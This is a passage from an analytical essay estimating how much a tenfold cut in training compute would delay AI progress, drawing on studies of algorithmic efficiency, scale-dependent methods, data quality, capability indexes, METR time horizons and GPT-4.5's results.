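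Whitfill found a hint that the bias in the 2024 paper makes progress look too fast. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while the paper's fit gave about 0.04. The rate of efficiency progress is the effect of time divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, the correction would reduce 0.45 OOM a year to 0.05, or 12 percent growth a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. He also simulated data in which efficiency grew by 45 percent a year. When methods and data size were moderately correlated, the estimate was 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the correlation.

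Later studies answer part of this objection. The two-step fit takes k from models that share the same methods, so differences between companies cannot distort that step. Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each developer and still found shared progress of about 3.5 times a year. They also confirmed that developers differ greatly, estimating that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Even after they allowed for developer and date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, a difference that one fixed number per company cannot capture. Whitfill's objection is a strong reason to distrust the exact figure from 2024, but it casts less doubt on the broader claim that efficiency improves severalfold each year.

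Nearly all of these estimates also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes.

### Leaders and followers

Some of the estimates differ because some measure catch-up progress and others measure progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers can distil the leader's model and copy published methods, and they know that the goal is achievable. Frontier progress is the factor by which better methods multiply the leading developers' effective compute as they reach new levels of capability. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach today's best performance, and nobody has trained a model to that level with the old methods.

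Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods improved 3.5-fold a year, but over the same period the compute needed for a low score fell at least 5-fold a year among major developers and at least 36-fold a year among all developers. At the frontier, they compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and found that extra compute could account for the entire improvement.

That last result probably overstates the role of compute. It relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 and more than OpenAI's chips could have supplied at the time. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without estimates from that source, they still found that compute was the main driver. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks better methods produced most of the progress in the two years to May 2025. He thinks a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest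 methods would not be much worse than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Mertens and colleagues exclude reasoning models, so both views could be right about the models they cover.

The conversion should use the frontier rate, because after a tenfold cut leading developers have to reach capabilities that no existing model has, so they have no stronger model to learn from. Catch-up progress matters only at the start, while they regain the capabilities that the best models had before the cut. A developer could match those models sooner than the formula predicts by distilling them, but surpassing them would still take better methods or more compute.

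Catch-up progress matters more for a law that regulates training runs above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as dangerous models took less compute to train, and that the approach would fail if a single consumer chip were enough to train one. The compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in just over four years if it falls threefold each year, and in about 18 months if it falls twentyfold each year.

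### Counting compute only once

The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues shows how closely a depends on c. Their equation for the growth of capability, rearranged and with γ for how strongly capability responds to compute, gives

a = (growth of capability / γ) − c.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew by 0.52 OOM a year. The paper estimates γ at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so effective compute must have grown by 0.52/0.454, or about 1.14 OOM a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, or 0.59 OOM. Subtracting that leaves 0.55 OOM a year, which is the paper's estimate of 3.5 times a year.

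Efficiency is thus the progress that remains after subtracting compute, so any compute growth left out of c ends up in a. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year and total training compute by 0.7, so a is really 0.5. A researcher who counts only pretraining compute, which grows by 0.2, will estimate a at 1.0. Adding that to the 0.7 for total compute counts the growth in reinforcement learning compute twice and gives 1.7 instead of 1.2. A tenfold cut then appears to delay AI by seven months, when the correct figure is ten.

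This mistake is easy to make with the published figures. The analysis that used Artificial Analysis scores counted mostly pretraining compute, and studies that include distilled models usually omit the larger model's compute. Epoch AI's best guess is meant to account for all training compute, so you can use it with a c that also counts all training compute.

Data is harder to classify. Greenblatt suggests that the compute AI systems use to generate practice problems for reinforcement learning can count as training compute. Writing better code to filter web pages resembles other research on methods. Practice problems that people are paid to build by the thousands fit neither category well. A developer accumulates these problems by spending money, much as it accumulates chips, but they do not multiply the value of each operation.

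The formula depends only on the sum of c and a, which can be estimated without deciding which of the two data belongs to. In the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, and a tenfold increase in compute added 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points. The sum is 0.55/0.39, or about 1.4 OOM a year. The time-horizon data give 1.14 OOM a year. At these rates, a tenfold cut would delay AI by between eight and a half and ten and a half months, a much narrower range than the separate estimates of a would suggest. Both estimates of the sum rely on a handful of model families, however.

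### A range for a

A reasonable low value for a is 0.3 OOM a year, or a doubling each year. It is at the bottom of Epoch AI's 80 percent interval and close to the bottom of the one from Whitfill and colleagues. It would be about right if selection bias had inflated the estimates considerably, but by less than the full factor of nine.

The central value is 0.7, or fivefold growth a year, between Greenblatt's estimate of 4.5 times and the two-step fit's 6 times. The two estimates of 3.5 times seem somewhat low for the frontier since 2024, because one excludes reasoning models and the other has little data on gains after pretraining. Adding the central value of 0.6 for c gives 1.3, which is between the two direct estimates of the sum.

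The high value is 1.2, or 16-fold growth, which is the median of the catch-up analysis. Leading developers could conceivably improve that fast, but they are unlikely to improve faster than followers, who can use many of the same methods and also learn from the leaders' models. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth falls between the central and high values.

With c at 0.6, a tenfold cut causes a lag of about 13 months at the low value of a, nine months at the central value and just under seven months at the high value.

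## Does a tenth of the computing power mean a tenth of the effective compute?

The lags calculated so far assume that better methods multiply compute by a fixed factor, so a developer that loses nine tenths of its compute also loses nine tenths of its effective compute. But some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A developer forced into smaller runs loses part of the benefit of these improvements as well as the compute itself, so its effective compute falls by more than nine tenths.

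Such improvements would help explain a puzzle in the efficiency estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in that time, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests two explanations, which have different implications for a cut. Developers may have greatly improved their training data, and a few changes of method may have become more valuable as training runs grew.

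### Lines with different slopes

Plot loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, after subtracting the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. For any one method, the best results fall close to a straight line:

L − L₀ = K × C^(−α)

C is training compute, K sets the height of the line, and α is its steepness. If a better method leaves α unchanged, the old and new lines are parallel and the saving in compute is the same at every scale. A scale-dependent improvement raises α, so the lines spread apart and the saving grows with the size of the training run.

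Setting the two losses equal shows how fast it grows. If the old method has steepness α₁ and the new one α₂, matching a new-method run of size C takes an amount of old-method compute proportional to C^(α₂/α₁). Dividing by C gives the gain:

gain ∝ C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

When the two slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant, as the basic formula assumes.

### Transformers against LSTMs

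For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured these slopes by training small language models of two designs. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's leading language models, relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. They trained models with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights on the same web text. For each design, they separately tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights.

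The transformer's line was steeper, with an α of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. A revision a year later raised these figures to 7.9 and 29. With the fitted slopes, the transformer's advantage grows as its training compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39.

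Gundlach and colleagues identified one other important scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, the researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. This correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of seven at 10²³ FLOP, according to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived.

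Other changes barely affected the slope. When the researchers undid four refinements made to the transformer since 2017, α fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the fixed multiplier is nearly right for improvements like these. Together, the four refinements cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, less than the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

The first version of the paper extended the fitted lines to about 10²³ FLOP and found a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 91 percent of that gain. The revision stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical compute in 2023, and finds a 3,360-fold gain, with 88 percent from scale-dependent changes. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, combined with steady growth in compute,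 could therefore account for most of the progress that had seemed to come from continuous invention.

### Using one unit for the cut and the trend

Suppose regulators cut a transformer training run to a tenth of its compute. The developer loses one order of magnitude (OOM) of transformer compute. But the LSTM compute needed to match the run falls by a factor of 10^1.39, or about 25, so the same loss of capability is 1.39 OOMs when measured in LSTM compute.

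The delay is the same in either unit, as long as yearly growth is measured in that unit too. The central values for yearly growth in physical compute (0.6 OOMs) and efficiency (0.7 OOMs) add up to 1.3 OOMs of effective compute. If that growth had been measured in LSTM compute, it would be 1.3/1.39, or 0.94, OOMs a year in transformer compute, because one OOM of transformer compute is worth 1.39 OOMs of LSTM compute.

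| Unit for the cut | Unit for yearly growth | Calculation | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM compute | LSTM compute | 1.39 / 1.30 | 12.8 |
| Transformer compute | Transformer compute | 1 / 0.94 | 12.8 |
| Transformer compute | LSTM compute | 1 / 1.30 | 9.2 |
| LSTM compute | Transformer compute | 1.39 / 0.94 | 17.8 |

The easiest mistake, shown in the third row, is to measure the cut in chips but take the growth rate from a study whose baseline is an old method. In this example, it makes the estimated delay more than a quarter too short.

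This mistake is more likely with some published estimates than with others. It is most likely with the threefold yearly rate from the 2024 study, because its data run from 2012 to 2023 and so cover both designs. The central value of 0.7 is safer because it relies on the two-step fit by Ho and colleagues, whose Llama models are all transformers. The direct estimates of total growth also compare transformers with transformers. In both cases, the cut and the trend are already in roughly the same unit, so the 13 months in the table is better treated as a warning than as a correction.

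A milder form of the problem may remain, because many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Gundlach and colleagues treated the compute saved by this design as a constant factor of at most two. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but if it does grow with compute, current models have a steeper line than the Llama families, and a tenfold cut causes a somewhat longer delay than those families suggest.

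### Progress that stops when compute stops growing

Efficiency measured against an old method keeps rising as training runs get larger, even if nobody discovers anything new. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their runs. By 2025, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM has grown tenfold, so a study that keeps the LSTM as its baseline records a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms haven't changed since the switch.

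Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can affect measured efficiency gains. They calculate the gain over time for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The gain grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant when measured against ordinary transformers, assuming, as they do, that a mixture of experts is always twice as efficient.

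If compute stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop too. Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, estimated the effect using the paper's first version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the compute developers actually used, but it would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress after that switch would have been much slower.

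This affects a prolonged restriction more than a single cut followed by renewed growth. Suppose regulators hold compute at a tenth of its former level, so that only better methods can make up the missing OOM. At 0.7 OOM a year, developers regain the old frontier after 17 months. But if the 0.7 had been measured in LSTM compute, only 0.34 OOM a year would be available to transformer developers without larger runs, and they would need three years. After a two-year restriction, developers would be past the old frontier in the first case but still short of it in the second. Forethought similarly thinks that caps on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities better than people assumed when they expected efficiency to triple each year regardless of run size.

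Recent history counts against the extreme version of this view. During the stall after GPT-4, training compute for most of the best models rose less than threefold. Even for a change as scale-dependent as the transformer, a threefold rise in compute increases the efficiency gain by only a factor of 1.5. If growing compute had been the main source of efficiency progress, that progress should have nearly stopped, but it didn't. Epoch AI thinks better data explain the continued progress more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Reinforcement learning also contributed a great deal.

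The benefit of reinforcement learning may depend on scale. Forethought considers this likely, because a model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off at lower performance than large ones. No experiment has yet measured how much compute this effect saves. A tenfold cut would probably still leave leading developers above the scale at which reinforcement learning starts to work, because a tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what GPT-4 used.

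### Data against model design

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, which mattered more than changes in the models in another experiment. For *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2. The data ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and data with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

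At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over six years, or 1.51 per year. The newest model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 per year. The two gains overlap, so together they cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year, which is less than the 44 that multiplying them would give.

That joint rate is 0.20 OOM a year. A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar figure. The small model nanochat matches GPT-2 for about a six-hundredth of what GPT-2 cost to train seven years earlier. By the post's guess, better learning algorithms contributed a factor of 5 and better data a factor of 8, with cheaper hardware and faster code supplying the rest. Algorithms and data together therefore gave a factor of 40 over seven years, or 0.23 OOM a year. Both rates are less than a third of the central value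 of 0.7 for leading developers.

Some of the difference probably comes from methods that neither comparison covers, such as reinforcement learning and the data that companies buy or generate. Scale may explain some of it too. Patel and Han argue that many changes to models were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting the work onto huge clusters of chips. At 10¹⁹ FLOP these changes save little compute. A developer forced back to smaller runs would lose some of the changes' benefit, which would lengthen the delay.

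Patel and Han expect better data, by contrast, to help less at larger scale. A small model has little capacity, so its developer must choose its training data carefully. A large model can absorb weaker material, and strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until the best choice is not to filter at all. If the gain from better data shrinks in larger runs, the new line is flatter than the old one and the correction for units reverses, so a tenfold cut removes less than one OOM, measured in the compute that the old data would have required. Developers with less compute could then recover some of the loss by filtering more strictly, which would shorten the delay.

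Progress in data also does not require training runs to grow, so it could continue during a restriction, but the supply of text limits it. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web archive, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by selecting from it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which might get around this limit.

### Measuring progress over months instead of years

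The amount by which scale-dependent methods inflate an estimate depends on how long the study keeps the same baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes this argument about a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Restricted developers would be in a similar position, since they would have to progress without larger training runs.

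Davidson uses invented numbers to describe a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and gets a gain of 3.3 times. That figure includes whatever the new methods gained from the larger run. To exclude it, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain available without more compute is 2.5 times.

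The distortion is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Suppose a new method scales more steeply than its predecessor, by the same margin as the transformer over the LSTM, and compute grows fourfold a year. If the company measures the method's gain three months after adopting it, growth in compute inflates the figure by 14 percent. The figure is inflated by 72 percent after a year and by a factor of 15 after five years. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months. If so, their internal estimates are nearly right for constant compute. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

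His argument supports using recent estimates based on recent models, but not the long historical studies, whose baselines stayed in place for years. It also suggests that developers would recover in less than the three years calculated above, which would give regulators a shorter delay.

### How far the small experiments reach

The largest runs in these experiments are far smaller than those a cut would affect. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs in the first version of Gundlach's paper stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the extrapolation went to 10²³. Even the 29-fold gain in the revision relies on the fitted line, because an LSTM would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the transformer at that point, and the largest LSTM run used about a tenth of that, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Grok 4's training run was more than seven OOMs larger than any of Patel and Han's.

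A small error in a slope produces a large error in the estimated gain when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, compared with their original estimate of 3,360. They also acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the difference, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have hardly tried to scale LSTMs. In every variant, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

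Small-scale tests can also overstate how well a method will work at large scale. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers discard such methods, so comparisons of successful methods omit them. Some might become useful again to a developer cut to a tenth of its compute.

The experiments show that a method's value can change with scale, but they can't establish how large the effect is between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the range that a tenfold cut would cover today. For a single cut followed by renewed growth, the central lag should probably rise only slightly, from nine months to perhaps ten, because the estimates behind it compare modern models with one another. For a period in which compute does not grow, 0.5 OOM a year seems a more reasonable central value for efficiency progress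 than 0.7. It is about midway between the full measured rate and the 0.34 that would remain if the whole trend had been measured against LSTMs. At 0.5 OOM a year, developers held to a tenth of their compute would need two years to regain the old frontier, even if the loss of chips did not slow their research.

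## How much capability does a factor of ten buy?

After a tenfold cut, developers reach any given level of effective compute about nine or ten months late. The effect of this delay depends on how much two models differ when one has ten times the effective compute of the other, and on whether abilities grow steadily across that gap. If abilities grow steadily, a restricted developer's models are moderately weaker at everything. If they arrive in jumps, the cut may make little difference for a time and then delay one important ability.

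### The power law for loss

Pretraining loss responds to compute very regularly. For any one method, it follows the power law by which Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs:

L = L₀ + K × C^(−α)

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody could predict every word of a text. The second term, which depends on training compute C, is the reducible loss. Cutting C to a tenth multiplies the reducible loss by 10^α, whatever C was before the cut.

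Gundlach's small transformers had an α of 0.093, so a tenfold cut would raise their reducible loss by 24 percent. Other experiments suggest a steeper curve. Whitfill cites an exponent of about 0.37 for data alone. If the exponent for model size is similar, and both model size and data grow with the square root of compute, α is half of that, about 0.185, and reducible loss would rise by about 53 percent. For a model with a total loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible, a tenfold cut would then raise the total to between 2.07 and 2.16, or by 4 to 8 percent.

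The curve is smooth, but we can't tell from it which abilities a model loses when its loss rises by 4 percent. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note that loss is hard to translate into anything that matters to society, such as effects on jobs or the potential for harm.

### Test scores

A more direct approach is to plot test scores against training compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) does this for GPQA Diamond, a set of roughly doctoral-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, scores rose about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, they rose about 17 points, with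 much more scatter.

These slopes describe models from early 2025 and before. Models have since largely solved both tests. David Rein, who worked on GPQA and is now at METR, which evaluates AI models, already called GPQA mostly saturated in September 2025 (AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). Once leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a model with a tenth of their compute may do so too, and the test no longer shows how much capability the cut removed.

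The slopes also don't isolate the effect of compute. Denain compared models from different years, and newer ones such as DeepSeek-R1 did better than older ones with the same compute. The comparison leaves out many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can follow progress for longer than any single test lasts. It covered 41 benchmarks by Epoch AI's count in mid-2026. To place benchmarks and models on one scale, Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

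score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (M − D)))

M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If s is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 percent and a model two units better scores 88 percent. A computer finds the values of M, D and s that best fit all the available scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both.

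Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI explains that a rise from 100 to 110 is, in theory, as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumed curve. Another curve might rank the models in much the same order but space them differently.

Within the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, which is about nine ECI points. Epoch AI's current scores allow a rough check. Models in a family share their training data, so compute grows in proportion to the number of weights. Llama 2's largest model has ten times as many weights as its smallest and scores 15 points more. Llama 3.1's largest has about 50 times as many as its smallest and scores 14 points more, or eight points per tenfold increase in compute.

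Within Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights added 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only five. The scores are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. Still, the evidence for a steady return to compute comes from a few families of models, all much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Time horizons

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

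1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, so that one very slow person does not distort it.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, usually six times each.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

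The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of several files probably contains a password, take people a few seconds. Writing a simple script to process a table of data, an example from AXRP's interview, takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest tasks, repairing a neural network after somebody has scrambled part of it, takes about eight hours.

GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance at every task of about that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of office work, because METR uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and its human testers have no previous experience of the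 project.

By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Forecasters usually treat each doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

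The human times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for the conversion, because a lag depends on the speed of progress rather than on the exact level.

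There are several estimates of how much a tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon:

- Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.454 gives 10^0.454, or 2.8 times.
- When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that five ECI points roughly matched a doubling. Nine points then give about 3.5 times.
- Ho and colleagues fitted a direct conversion from their capability score to time horizons, which gives about 4.2 times.
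- A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, gives five times. Its author found that release date predicted task length better than compute did, so some of this gain probably comes from better methods.

A tenfold cut would therefore reduce a 10-hour task horizon to between 2 and 3.5 hours. With horizons doubling every few months, progress at the old pace would recover the loss within about a year.

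### Compared with differences between people

Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research is that a developer could use a tenfold gain to run three times as many copies of a model, at 1.25 times the speed, with each copy better by a little over one standard deviation of ability within a human profession. In a profession of two million people with normally distributed ability, someone four standard deviations above the median ranks about 63rd, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. A tenfold cut would be roughly equivalent to that drop for a model near the top of a profession.

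Greenblatt based the figure mainly on exams. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, he converted each model's percentile among human candidates into standard deviations from the average, then took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the math and verbal parts of a graduate admission test, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The average lead was 1.2. He thinks GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, so the gain per OOM is 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations.

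Reasoning models gave a similar result. OpenAI's models improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and on a mathematics exam from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Redwood Research finds a similar increase plausible from o1-preview to o1.

Greenblatt attaches "huge error bars" to the estimate, and other comparisons give higher figures. In people, a 12 percent larger brain goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Extending that relationship to a tenfold increase would give six standard deviations, or perhaps two to three under less generous assumptions. A comparison with the Go program AlphaGo Zero gives two to four standard deviations. He gives more weight to the record of language models, which seems right because the cut would affect language models.

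Even so, a standard deviation on an exam may not mean the same for a model as for a person. People who do well on a law school exam tend to have other abilities that lawyers need, while a model can be far better than people at some parts of a job and worse at others. The estimate is still useful as a rough guide, and it suggests that a tenfold difference in compute is neither trivial nor enormous.

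### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups reported that some abilities changed unpredictably as language models grew. Models might fail at a task until they reached a certain size, then quickly become good at it as they grew further. Other researchers replied that such jumps could come from how the task was scored or from tests with too few questions.

All-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into a jump in scores. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every one right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of a mistake at each step halves from one row of the table to the next.

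| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |

A researcher who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no successes at first and then a steep rise. With only 50 attempts, the model in the first row would probably never succeed, so the ability would later seem to appear suddenly. Giving credit for each step would show steady improvement throughout.

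Schaeffer and colleagues found another reason why individual abilities are hard to predict. They tested five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute. On one science benchmark, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it might have written next, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share dropped to 40 percent when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, and it was lower still when they counted only whether the model chose correctly.

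Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because they depend on how a model's probabilities for the wrong options change, as well as its probability for the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20 percent and the most probable wrong option 10 percent, while a larger model gives them 30 and 35 percent. The larger model is more confident in the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong where the small model got it right.

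Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives credit for degrees of confidence, and it did not restore the lost predictability. This weakens the view that better scoring would make every jump disappear. However, they tested only models with at most about 13 billion weights, and only on multiple-choice questions. They also cite work in which averages over dozens of benchmarks followed compute more clearly than individual tasks did, which supports using a broad index to calculate the lag.

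The all-or-nothing score may be the right way to judge danger, though. Someone who wants a model to break into a computer network needs the whole attack to work, so 18 correct steps out of 20 may be useless. A broad index could rise steadily while a model went from almost never completing such an attack to completing it most of the time.

The slope of the benchmark curve determines how much a tenfold cut matters for a particular task. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, losing 0.39 units of capability reduces a score of 50 percent to 40 percent. With a slope of 5, the same loss reduces it to 13 percent. Epoch AI notes that on benchmarks with steep curves, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

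A threshold of this kind makes the timing of the cut much more important, though it does not change the length of the lag. Buterin wanted to use his switch at a critical moment, but if individual abilities are hard to predict, regulators may not recognise that moment in advance. A cut made just after a dangerous ability appears does not remove the models that already have it.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the best-known public test of a large increase in pretraining. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, but people commonly assume it used about ten times as much as GPT-4. The table gives Epoch AI's ECI scores for GPT-4.5 and some other OpenAI models.

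| Model | Release | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o, updated version | November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |

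GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more than GPT-4, but the two are almost two years apart, so better methods must have contributed. GPT-4o is a closer comparison because it had newer methods and probably not much more compute than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored eight points more than GPT-4o, close to the nine expected from a tenfold increase in compute, based on the Llama families. It was also the highest-scoring model without reasoning training at the time, two points above the trend for such models. This suggests that more pretraining compute still improved general capability about as much as before.

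The disappointment came from the comparison with reasoning models. o1-mini had reached almost the same score five months earlier, and o1 was five points ahead. A very large increase in pretraining had produced a model less capable than one OpenAI's customers could already use.

But GPT-4.5 lacked the later training that made o1 strong, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of GPT-4.5's extra compute. The effect of such training is easier to isolate in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base as its ordinary model V3. R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3. If similar training had added as much to GPT-4.5, the model would have reached about 144, matching the trend for leading reasoning models that month. If it had added the 13 points that separate GPT-4o from o1, GPT-4.5 would have reached about 151, about six months ahead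 of the trend.

OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so nobody knows which figure is closer. The lead could be anywhere from zero to about six months, which is two thirds of the central estimate of nine months. GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't refute the conversion, but it is weak evidence for it.

### When the lag in compute is also a lag in abilities

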